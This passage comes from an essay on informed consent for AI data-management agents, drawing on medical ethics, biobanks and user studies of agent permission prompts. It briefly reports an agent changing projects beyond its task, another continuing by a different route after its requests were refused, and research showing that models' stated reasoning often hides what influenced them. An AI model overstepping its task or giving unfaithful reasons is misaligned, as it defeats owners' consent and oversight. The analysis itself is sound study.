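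Jenkins and colleagues mention a similar remedy, in which the agent would learn what the user wants and ask only when it deviates from its expected path. They consider where to set the threshold an open question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the system could start approving them automatically. Both schemes follow the consent rule only if the owner has agreed to what the AI may do without asking, which requires more than the AI predicting her answer.

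### What a coarser unit costs

Cookie notices also suggest what people lose when one answer covers several choices. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. It found that visitors were more willing to accept tracking when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow cookies for each category or company. With a single choice, someone who would have allowed statistics but refused advertising has to accept both or neither, and bundling appears to lead more people to accept.

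An owner who approves plans has the same difficulty. If she wants 24 of the 25 operations but objects to one, she has to accept that one or reject the whole plan. Some tools let the user edit a proposed action before approving it, which makes the consent more specific but takes longer.

An owner knows the least about what she is approving when she approves a rule. If she allows the AI to "delete duplicates", she knows what kind of file it will delete, but not which files, how many or when. If 60 of the 9,000 duplicates are in the album she shares with her sister, she has authorised their deletion, though she might have refused if the AI had asked about them separately.

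A rule also applies to future cases she cannot yet picture, and it may be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner report that once a user has let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the app offers no way to revoke that permission. A new session starts without it, but reopening the old session brings it back. Of the 21 research systems they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

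Wang and colleagues describe how "always allow" buttons and session-wide permissions steadily widen what an agent may do, and how there is no systematic way to narrow it again. An owner who clicks "always allow" for one new class of action each week will have authorised 52 classes after a year, and may never have seen them in one list.

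## What makes consent informed

An owner who approves 12 plans a day instead of 300 operations has time to read each plan, but her approval meets the consent rule only if she also knows what the plan will do to her data. Lukyanenko requires her to be "fully informed" but does not explain what she must know or understand. Medical ethics has the most developed account of informed consent, because doctors and researchers also propose technical procedures to people who have to live with the results.

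### The standard elements

The Nuremberg Code responded to the cruelty of Nazi experiments by making the subject's voluntary consent essential to medical research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement also came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century, where it replaced trust in the doctor's judgement. Bioethicists usually break it into five elements:

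- Disclosure: whoever proposes the act provides the relevant facts.
- Comprehension: the person deciding understands them.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates her answer.
- Competence: she is capable of making this kind of decision.
- Authorisation: she gives permission for the act. Many lists simply call this element "consent".

Faden and Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising an act, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. In the second, she gives it by satisfying an institution's rules, such as by signing a hospital form. Either can occur without the other, as when a patient signs a form she has not read, or a teenager fully understands an operation that the law does not let him authorise. Epstein (2006), in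 *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, notes a long-standing criticism that legally valid consent often failed to reflect an autonomous decision. An approval log records consent only in the institutional sense, since it shows only that someone clicked "allow" and when.

Friedman, Felten and Millett adapted the elements to websites in 2000. According to Everyday Ethics' *Model for Informed Consent Online*, their model says designers should describe the potential effects of choices, not the technical mechanisms, and give users control over the "nuisance factor". Later versions of the model turn this last concern into a sixth component, minimal distraction. Medicine had less need for it because few patients consent to surgery more than a handful of times, whereas software can request consent many times a day. Minimal distraction conflicts with disclosure because every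 added fact takes time to read.

Nobody can be "fully informed" if that means knowing every fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for choosing which facts to disclose, and they would give different results for the agent that wants to delete 212 duplicates from the Holidays folder:

- The professional standard requires whatever people in the field customarily mention. For storage software that is probably the number of files and whether they go to a recycle bin.
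- The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable owner would find pertinent, which would include the fact that some copies are in a shared album.
- The individual standard requires whatever this owner would find pertinent, given her own values. Perhaps one copy has a caption that her late father typed.

The individual standard comes closest to Lukyanenko's wording, but the AI could meet it only if it knew what the owner cares about before asking her. The reasonable person standard is probably the most a designer can aim for. American, English and Welsh courts rely less on the professional standard than they used to, partly because doctors have no settled convention about what to mention. People who build AI data managers are even further from having one.

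### The elements applied to an automated decision

Suppose a firm's agent asks the office manager every Friday for approval to run "tidy_archive", a script (a file of stored commands). The manager has approved it 20 times. This week a colleague edited the script, and it now also erases contracts more than seven years old. The request looks the same as before because it shows only the command and the folder.

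The request is accurate, but the text of the command contains almost none of the information the manager needs. She needs to know that 340 contracts will disappear, whether anyone can reverse this, and what the alternatives are, including leaving the contracts alone. She also needs to know what the agent is unsure about, such as whether some of the contracts are still in force.

The office manager's comprehension fails too, although she understands every word of the request. O'Neill explains in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that people consent to an act under a description, and their consent does not automatically extend to what the description implies or what the act causes. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue,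 but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. Similarly, the office manager has consented to "run tidy_archive" but not to the loss of 340 contracts, even though running the script erases them. Printing all 400 lines of the script in the request would fix the disclosure but would not improve her comprehension.

Whether consent is voluntary depends on what happens if the owner refuses. Suppose an agent will not back up her files unless she lets it read her email. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold, roughly, that a person is coerced when someone threatens to leave her much worse off than she is now, or ought to be, if she refuses. If the agent needs to read the email to back up its attachments, refusing only means that the attachments are not backed up, just as a patient who refuses surgery does not get it. But if the provider does not need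 the email and withholds the backups to get it, the provider takes away an option she should have had. An owner who keeps everything in one system is especially vulnerable to this pressure because she cannot easily leave. The software should therefore let her refuse one act without losing the rest of the service.

Competence is the general capacity to decide. It requires no technical expertise, and a healthy adult owner usually has it. Authorisation requires an act that expresses her decision, such as signing a form or clicking "allow".

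Medicine does not require all this for every act. A nurse drawing blood does not owe a patient who is unaware of the remote risks of a clean needle a long explanation of them, and American regulations waive some consent requirements for research with minimal risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that robust consent is needed more when an intervention is riskier, has a greater impact or intrudes more on privacy, and when the practitioner is unsupervised or has conflicting interests. If "any decision" in Lukyanenko's rule includes minor ones such as renaming a file, the rule is stricter than medicine, the field it borrows from.

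### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), start by asking why anyone needs consent, and answer that it waives a particular obligation for a particular purpose. A patient who consents to an operation waives the surgeon's duty not to cut her for that operation, but the surgeon's other duties to her remain. A review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), explains that how demanding the consent should be depends on what she waives, so heart surgery requires much more than taking a pulse.

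Manson and O'Neill also argue that a doctor can disclose everything and still fail to communicate, because patients doubt what they hear, misunderstand it and draw their own conclusions. They therefore reject the picture of information as something that passes through a pipe from doctor to patient. More specific consent is not always better either. On the standard view, the natural response to a failure of consent is a longer form, and Manson and O'Neill think medicine has kept responding this way until nobody can comply with the requirements.

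To apply the waiver view to a data-management AI, someone would first have to list the AI's default obligations to the owner. A plausible list would forbid the AI to erase the last copy of a file, show data to anyone new, change what a record means, or work outside the locations the owner assigned. An approval request would then name the obligation to be waived, the files concerned and the period the waiver covers. If the owner lets the AI erase 340 contracts, she waives its duty to keep them but not its duty to keep them private, so the AI may not send them to an outside archive before erasing them. Renaming a draft in a working folder would breach none of the listed obligations, so it would need no consent. *Consent as a compositional act* takes a similar approach to research data, arguing that people seeking consent should work out what participants legitimately expect and then state where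 the research might depart from those expectations.

Whether this view lets the AI avoid asking about everything depends on what is on the list. Surgeons' duties have a long history in law and practice, while a data manager's duties depend on what its designers and owner write down. If Lukyanenko's "full control" gives the owner a claim against every unrequested change, every change needs a waiver, and the AI must again make 300 requests a day.

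A waiver also requires understanding. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. The office manager could hardly waive her claim to the contracts when she did not know they were at stake. It seems best to use the waiver view to decide when the AI must ask and how much it must explain, and the standard elements to decide whether the owner's answer counts. Manson and O'Neill might not object to this division, but it is hard to tell because, according to the review, they discuss almost no actual cases.

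In her 2003 article, O'Neill offers two practical requirements for informed consent. People should be able to get more information easily whenever they want it, and they should be able to withdraw their consent. To meet the first requirement, a request could show a one-line summary that opens to a list of files and then to the full script. An owner who reads only the summary has judged that it is enough. Withdrawal works well for continuing access, such as an agent's right to read a calendar. It fails for permanent deletion and disclosure, just as O'Neill concedes that it fails for surgery such as the removal of an appendix. Owners therefore need better information before they approve these acts, because withdrawing consent later will not reverse them.

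### Approval, permission, instruction and acquiescence

Several other things look like consent in a log or a settings page:

| | What the owner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Freely permits an act she understands | She learns that 340 contracts will be lost permanently, checks the list with her lawyer and agrees |
| Approval | Says yes to a request | She clicks "allow" on "Run tidy_archive?" between two meetings |
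| Permission | Gives the agent the technical ability to act | She lets it write to the whole Accounts folder |
| Instruction | Sets a task | She types "make room on the shared drive" |
| Acquiescence | Does not object | She ignores a notice that archiving starts at midnight |

An owner who gives an instruction consents to its goal, and consents to the means only if they can see what those means are. By O'Neill's argument, someone who asked for room on the drive has not necessarily agreed to the deletion of the contracts, even though deleting them would make room. Permission is similarly limited, because a person who gives a cleaner the keys to the house has not agreed to let him empty the safe.

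Silence is weak evidence of consent. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill warns that implied consent can end up covering everything a person does not actively oppose, even though people may stay silent because they have not noticed, do not understand or fear the cost of objecting. A patient who holds out her arm to a nurse with a syringe does consent, because by convention the gesture means agreement. An office could likewise establish that silence after an archiving notice means approval, provided that everyone knew the rule, but this would still not show that someone who was on holiday and missed the notice had agreed.

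People confused consent with paperwork long before software consent prompts existed. In polls cited by another encyclopedia's entry, also called *Informed Consent*, most American physicians took the term to mean a signed form or a disclosure. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) take up a stricter idea from recent privacy law scholarship, "demonstrably informed consent", which requires whoever designs the consent mechanism to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms with serious consequences. For a data-management AI, the provider would have to show that owners understand the AI's requests, and a log of clicks would not be enough.

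A refusal does not have to meet any of these requirements. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on disability and liberty, argues that an objection counts even from someone who could not have given valid consent, because refusing does not exercise a power over anyone. An owner who does not understand a request can say no, and the AI has no grounds for discounting her answer as uninformed.

### What people know when they press "allow"

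For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or do without the app. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the online respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Since 2015, Android apps have asked for sensitive permissions while running, so these figures describe the older system. They still suggest that people can press "accept" regularly for years without learning what it permits.

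An agent's commands are harder for the owner to judge than Android permissions, which came from a fixed list, because the agent composes its commands as it works. The owner has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes, and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes. They then turned the findings into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were not sure whether they had.

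Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of agents as partial or absent. One said of how agents work internally, "I only understand the output". In the survey, however, 73.0% of respondents claimed full understanding. The difference may come from the method, since an interviewer can ask exactly what someone understands, while a survey respondent only has to tick a box. In the same survey, 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third of respondents must have reported both full understanding and this doubt, which are hard to reconcile.

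People mostly gained their understanding by inspecting the agent's work after it was done. Among survey respondents, 73.9% reviewed the changes by hand and 67.0% looked at logs or the agent's displayed reasoning. Reviewing work afterward is a sensible way to supervise code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but it does not make the approval informed, because people gain the knowledge only after they have made the decision.

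Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. Respondents could choose several answers, and 33.6% said they skimmed, 31.8% checked which file the request named and 20.6% approved by default. More respondents looked closely when a request seemed risky or unusual, with 76.6% giving more scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% to unexpected requests. A familiar request that hides an unexpected act, such as the edited "tidy_archive", would not prompt either kind of extra scrutiny.

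Most respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). Fewer ruled out deletion altogether (23.4%), though 69.2% were less likely to allow it. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only access. Together with the refusal to share sensitive data, this suggests that people's comfort with read access depends on what the agent reads.

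Two interviewees' experiences bear on the difference between permission and consent. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. It had permission to make those changes, but nobody had consented to them. Another refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action, such as "do not read my passwords file", and ruling out a whole approach, such as "do not do anything that needs my password".

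The study relies on volunteers' self-reports, and nobody tested whether respondents had understood a given request. The participants also work with software professionally. Owners who don't work with software would probably understand less about commands, though they might know more about which of their files matter.

### When the only description comes from the AI

In each case so far, the owner could in principle learn what the act would do, though often her only source is the AI. Patients rely on surgeons in a similar way, but a patient can get a second opinion, and a surgeon who lies risks his licence. An owner who reads "these files are duplicates" usually has nothing to check the claim against.

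According to O'Neill's 2001 article, when a description misstates the act or leaves out something important, the consent is misdirected and does not make the act legitimate. This applies even if the error is an honest mistake. If an agent mistakes 60 edited photographs for exact copies and the owner approves "delete 212 duplicates", she has not consented to losing those 60.

Even a true description can influence the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions doctors who begin and end a prognosis with the hopeful news, and it leaves open whether such mild manipulation invalidates consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) argues that informing people may not protect them from a machine that exploits their social instincts. It cites an experiment in which a robot got people to pour orange juice over a plant. Much of the argument depends on the robot's physical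 presence, so it applies only weakly to requests made in text. But an agent that has read all of an owner's correspondence would have plenty of material for wording a request persuasively.

The obvious remedy is to get a description from another source. Ordinary software can compare files byte by byte, list those a command would remove, or run the command on a copy and report the differences. Lukyanenko's Direct Access channel would let the owner look at the data for herself. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asked a second agent to check the first. A second agent is less reliable than a mechanical comparison because it might misread the same folder names, but it can question the purpose of an action as well as count files.

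### When the stated reason is not the real one

A byte-by-byte comparison can confirm that the files are duplicates, but not that the AI chose to delete them for the reason it gave. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer, and a language model can produce a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

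Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. They found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of cases for the small model GPT-4o mini and in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The two studies measure different things, so the same model can do badly in one and well in the other. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and neither study involved an agent managing files. Together they show that a stated reason can be wrong, but neither gives a rate that an owner could apply to her own data manager.

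When an agent misstates its reason for a proposal, the effect on the user's consent depends on whether she needs that reason to decide. If the agent proposes to delete exact duplicates "to free space", she can verify that they are duplicates and see how much space she would gain, so the agent's actual reason hardly matters. But if the agent ranks 50,000 files and proposes to archive the 3,000 "least important to you", she has only the stated reason to judge by. If the agent actually ranked the files by size, she has agreed to a different proposal from the one it carries out.

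A request for approval should therefore rely as far as possible on facts about the data that someone can check, and present the AI's reason as a claim. The owner can then give informed consent to the action, even if she never learns how the AI reached its proposal.

### When the owner cannot judge

Lukyanenko wants an AI data manager because people can no longer cope with their data. The people who need it most are therefore the least able to assess its proposals. For example, an owner who could tell whether merging two customer databases was sound might not need the AI to do it.

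Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand. In Faden and Beauchamp's first sense of informed consent, which requires autonomous authorisation, a patient who does not grasp the main risks has not consented, even if the doctor has explained them repeatedly. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand everything the other party ought to disclose. Others think a fair opportunity to decide is enough, or that consent is valid if the person knows she understands poorly and chooses to go ahead anyway. On these more lenient views, an owner could approve the merger while admitting she cannot follow it.

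This seems right for a patient who faces one operation with a doctor who owes her care and answers to a professional body. It is less convincing for an owner who would have to say "I don't follow this, but go ahead" several times a day to a system that isn't comparably accountable. She would be trusting the AI, which may be reasonable, but her approvals would no longer provide the check that the argument from safety depends on.

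However, an owner can make many of the necessary judgements without technical knowledge. She may not know how to verify that a copy is complete, but she knows which clients are difficult, which photographs her sister would miss and who must never see the personnel files. A data manager could ask her about the effects of a decision and leave the verification to software or a specialist she trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests something similar about studies of anonymised health records, where the main risk is a breach of data security. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, so legal and technical safeguards may protect them better than asking for their consent.

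The division fails when the difficulty is the amount of data. No training would enable a person to decide whether to keep each of 50,000 photographs, even though deciding about one takes no special training. O'Neill wrote in 2001 that the quantity and complexity of information in genetic databases would be too much for even people with a high level of scientific education. An owner with too many files to review can look at a sample and consent to the policy that sorted them, but she is then authorising the treatment of files she has never seen.

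## Consent given in advance

An owner who approves a policy for sorting 50,000 files consents before she knows what will happen to most of them. The loose reading of Lukyanenko's rule depends on consent of this sort, which takes four main forms:

- Blanket consent covers everything, as in "manage my data as you see fit".
- Consent by category covers a class of acts, such as deleting duplicates. A standing rule of "allow" gives it, and a rule of "never" refuses it.
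- Learned consent has no stated rule. The software infers from the owner's past choices what she would say now, much as the Guardian in Lukyanenko's design learns her patterns.
- Dynamic consent keeps the owner informed of new uses and lets her revise her choices whenever she likes.

Blanket consent fails the consent rule because the owner can't understand acts that nobody has described to her. The other forms are harder to judge, and medical researchers have argued about similar ones since the 1990s.

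### The biobank precedent

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data from many people for researchers to reuse over years. Researchers used to seek consent for each study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains that this became impractical because a biobank may supply hundreds of studies a year and recruits donors before anyone has thought of most of those studies.

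Many biobanks use broad consent. Donors agree once to certain kinds of research under stated safeguards, and an ethics committee reviews each study. In a variant called tiered consent, donors choose which categories of research to allow, for example cancer research but nothing commercial. Under meta-consent, they also choose how the biobank should ask them, so a donor might give a single yes to public health research but ask to be consulted about each study with military uses.

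Critics object that people cannot be informed about research that has not been planned, and a regulator has taken a similar view. *Dynamic Consent* by Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) reports that Sweden's data inspectorate temporarily suspended LifeGene in 2013 because the biobank's broad consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules.

Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that consent should inform people about the risks that matter. For a donor, the main risk is a leak of personal information, and its likelihood depends much more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on the topic of any one study. She can learn about the biobank's data practices when she enrols.

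Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that broad consent protects donors' values less well, and letting donors choose categories of research doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a woman allows cancer research on the assumption that it does not involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes a standard technique in one branch of cancer research. The biobank has a record of the category she allowed but not her reasons, so it gives her samples to a project she would have refused. Mikkelsen and colleagues would therefore add to broad consent a separate check that each new study falls within its scope. Donors would also receive regular news about the research, without which their consent would no longer be valid.

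Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, argue against asking donors about every study, even where software makes it easy. They reason that if broad consent could never be informed, donors who wanted to give it would not be allowed to. They also distinguish telling donors about each study from asking their permission, since a donor who hears about a study she dislikes can withdraw. They deny that more choices always mean more autonomy. Their fictional donor, Melvin, might reject a study because he pressed the wrong button or because a woman leads it, and they see no duty to act on such a refusal.

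The distinction between telling and asking applies well to a data-management AI, which could report every night on what it did under a rule. The argument about Melvin applies less well because his whims restrict research that benefits other people, whereas an owner's whims about her own holiday photographs mostly affect her. Full control over her data presumably includes the freedom to make silly decisions about it.

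Evidence on what donors choose is easy to misread. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,212 people in an Australian project that screened couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Participants could answer ten optional questions about future uses of their samples and data. Only 23.5% did, and the rest gave broad consent.

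That probably has more to do with where the questions were than with a strong preference for broad consent. The main website put them on an optional page, and 91.3% of the people who made no choices there never opened that page. Another version of the enrolment form led everyone to the page, and 87.2% of the 86 people who used that version without help answered the questions. Those who answered also drew distinctions that a single yes would have hidden. For example, 78.2% allowed universities to use their data, but only 33.7% allowed companies to.

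People rarely revise their choices. In the Australian project, 282 people changed theirs, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. The CHRIS study in northern Italy has used dynamic consent since 2011, with more than 13,000 participants. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports few changes, although participants valued being able to make them. The low number of changes doesn't show that the old choices still reflect what people want, because some people may have forgotten making them. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research suggesting that donors' first preferences do not reliably predict their long-term opinions.

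CHRIS also asks participants what should happen to their samples and data if they die or lose capacity. Participants can choose to have these destroyed, anonymised or used for further research within the limits of their consent. The owner of a data-management AI could leave a similar instruction so that the AI would not have to stop or guess.

Biobanks are only a partial precedent. Broad consent is defensible there largely because the main risk comes from how the institution handles data in general. The same is true of some of a data manager's work, such as choosing a storage format or a backup schedule. But the harm from deletion or disclosure depends on which file the AI deletes or who receives the data, so an owner who knows only the general policy may not know the most important fact.

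### Decisions that cannot wait

Doctors may treat a patient without consent in an emergency. Broadly, the exception applies when the patient cannot decide, delay would seriously endanger her, and there is no time to find someone who may decide for her. It covers only treatment that cannot wait, and it does not override a refusal the doctor knows about. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario appeal court held a doctor liable for giving blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it.

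Suppose ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment, starts encrypting a firm's shared drive at three in the morning. The AI can disconnect the drive, or it can wait for the owner to wake up and lose thousands of files. Disconnecting the drive is easy to undo and prevents a serious loss, so an exception modelled on the medical one would cover it, but would not cover wiping the drive or paying the ransom.

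Unlike the unconscious patient, the owner is only asleep, so the AI should also try to call her. She could also have foreseen an attack and written a rule such as "disconnect any drive under attack, then phone me". The AI would then be acting with her consent, whereas the emergency exception justifies acting without consent by the harm prevented. Lukyanenko's wording contains no exception, so an owner who wants to follow it needs the rule. The rule should exclude emergencies the AI itself caused, for example by not reporting a full disk it noticed a week earlier.

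### An experiment with standing rules

Yan also measured how well standing rules stop an assistant from going beyond its task. The 113 participants, all living in the United States and none working in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach:

- phoning the airport to confirm a flight
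- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

The first group allowed or refused every action. The second group had automated review: a language model decided beforehand which actions could run without approval, and participants allowed or refused the rest. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories before the day began. All participants saw the same descriptions of the actions.

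| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required work in all three groups.

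This is evidence for asking each time and against the expectation that people protect themselves better when they decide calmly in advance. However, most participants did not really decide in advance. They chose "never" for 16 of the 140 rules and "allow" for 10. For the other 114 they chose "ask", which postpones the decision and so gives no advance consent.

The 35 people with rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into requests, of which people approved 133. So people had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

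Participants rarely chose "never". When they did, it stopped all the overreach it covered, but it also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, it would have blocked no required actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it there, while 23 chose "ask". They had to choose without knowing which actions would come up, as will an owner who writes rules for next year.

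Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved so many requests. For example, they approved 48.4% of the requests to post publicly about the trip, compared with 20.6% among people asked to approve each action. Some of this difference could be selection, since the people most opposed to an act may have chosen "never" and received no request. But selection cannot explain the gap in how much overreach was blocked, because that figure includes the actions "never" stopped. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

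Before the day, participants had also answered questions about what they would want in similar cases. They later received 56 requests for overreach actions that matched cases where they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. The consent rule would normally follow the later answer, since people may change their minds and the request gave details that the earlier question lacked. But an owner who knows that she gives in when an assistant is waiting might want her earlier answer to bind her, as Ulysses ordered his crew to ignore him once he heard the Sirens. The AI would then have to disregard her later approval, which is hard to reconcile with full control.

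The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. The four categories were coarse, so participants may have chosen "ask" only because no narrower rule was available. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The result was similar without them, with a gap of 25.0 points, but that left only 16 people in the rules group.

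Yan also defines overreach as going beyond the task, which differs from going against the person's wishes. All 31 people with rules who received the request to phone the airport approved it, and some may have welcomed the call. The blocking rate therefore measures protection against unrequested acts, not how informed the approvals were. Results from a day of 18 requests also cannot show how well people would handle 300.

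### Predicting what the owner would say

If people are reluctant to write firm rules, software could try to infer the rules from their answers to questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with 205 respondents in the United States. Respondents considered tasks for an imaginary assistant, such as retrieving tax details, and said whether it could share particular data with particular tools. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

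The predictor combines two methods. A language model bases its prediction on some of a person's earlier decisions and on facts such as her age and her concern for privacy. A second program finds people who made similar choices and infers her answer from theirs. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When Wu and colleagues counted only the model's high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the owner would still have to answer the rest.

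The 85.1% should also be compared with the score of a program that always said yes. That program would have been right about 69% of the time, because about 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions to share. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always saying yes. With the record it did much better, but it still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

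The predictor performed worst on some of the most sensitive data. It was right 59.1% of the time about payment details and 71.4% of the time about driving licence numbers. Most of these errors were refusals of requests that the person would have allowed, which are safer than wrong approvals. Still, someone whose data manager handles her bank records has little reason to be reassured by the predictor's higher accuracy on music tastes.

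Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on answers of "always" and "never", which on average made up less than half of all answers. In the rest, people said they wanted to be asked again next time. The correct prediction for those cases is arguably that the owner wants to decide for herself, but the test did not measure whether the predictor could recognise them.

A perfect predictor would also copy people's mistakes. When respondents wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. The software would learn to share that data, and the owner might never get a request that would let her notice the error.

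Learned consent therefore falls short of the consent rule even when the predictions are good. An owner could authorise the predictor ("answer for me when you are confident"), but the limits of that authorisation would depend on a confidence score she can't interpret, and partly on other people's choices. Yan suggests a better approach, in which the software notices that an owner keeps approving messages to the same recipient, proposes a rule for that recipient and lets her confirm it. The software only drafts the rule, and the owner consents to it after reading it.

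### Automatic indexing in Azure SQL Database

Database owners let software make changes under a standing rule well before the current AI agents existed. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find records without reading a whole table. A good index can make searches far faster, but each one takes up space and slows down changes to the data. Choosing indexes is difficult even for specialists. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das et al., 2019) describes a service that chooses them for customers of Microsoft's cloud database.

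The service studies how people use a database and recommends indexes to add or remove. The owner can review them and apply the ones she wants, or let the service apply them automatically. If she chooses the automatic option, the service compares performance before and after each change and reverses the change if performance gets worse. Under defaults that Microsoft introduced in March 2020, the service does not create or drop indexes automatically unless the owner turns those options on.

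Managing indexes is a good case for advance consent. An index does not alter the content of any record, so the owner can foresee the kinds of effect it will have, mainly on speed and storage. The software can measure whether the change helped and undo it if not. The instruction "Delete files I no longer need" has none of these features. The software cannot measure the next day whether the owner needed a deleted letter, and she may discover the loss only when she looks for the letter two years later.

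### When a standing rule counts as consent

Suppose an owner writes this rule: "Until 31 March, delete exact duplicates in Holidays if another copy stays in the same folder and nobody else uses the one you delete. Keep deleted files for 30 days and send me a list every Sunday." She doesn't know which files the AI will delete, but she knows what will happen to them and what she could lose. This seems to count as informed consent, at least under the reasonable person standard of disclosure, but it does not satisfy the strict reading of Lukyanenko's rule.

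The rule's scope is clear because both the owner and the software can tell whether a file is an exact duplicate. A rule about "clutter" would leave the AI to decide what she had agreed to. Broader categories are harder to apply. Yan tested a language model that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions, and found that a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Software can therefore misapply even a clear refusal. If the AI is unsure whether a rule covers an act, it should ask the owner.

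Advance consent also requires that the owner could foresee the outcomes she would mind. She need not imagine each file, but if a rule leads to a result that would have changed her answer, such as the loss of 60 photographs from her sister's album, it is doubtful that she consented to it, even if the rule's wording covers it. Before turning a rule on, she could ask for a list of what it would have done last month, and if the list surprises her, she does not yet understand the rule.

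The end date matters because circumstances change and people forget their rules. Some events should end a rule early, such as a new employee gaining access to a folder, or an update that gives the AI abilities it lacked when the owner wrote the rule. The second case resembles the arrival of cloning in cancer research. The condition that Mikkelsen and colleagues attach to broad consent would also work here, so that the rule lapses if the Sunday lists stop arriving.

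Finally, the owner has to be able to revoke the rule as easily as she made it. Revoking it helps little if she learns about a deletion only after it is permanent, so the list arrives weekly and the files stay for 30 days. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a similar arrangement for medical data, in which patients give general consent, hear regularly about finished and planned studies, and can withdraw from particular ones.

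General consent given in advance doesn't work well for disclosure to outsiders, because a recipient can't be made to forget. An owner might still consent in advance to sending her accountant each month's invoices, since she knows the recipient, the kind of document and the purpose. She could not give informed consent in advance to sending "relevant files" to "anyone who needs them".

### Whether an AI reviewer can say yes for the owner

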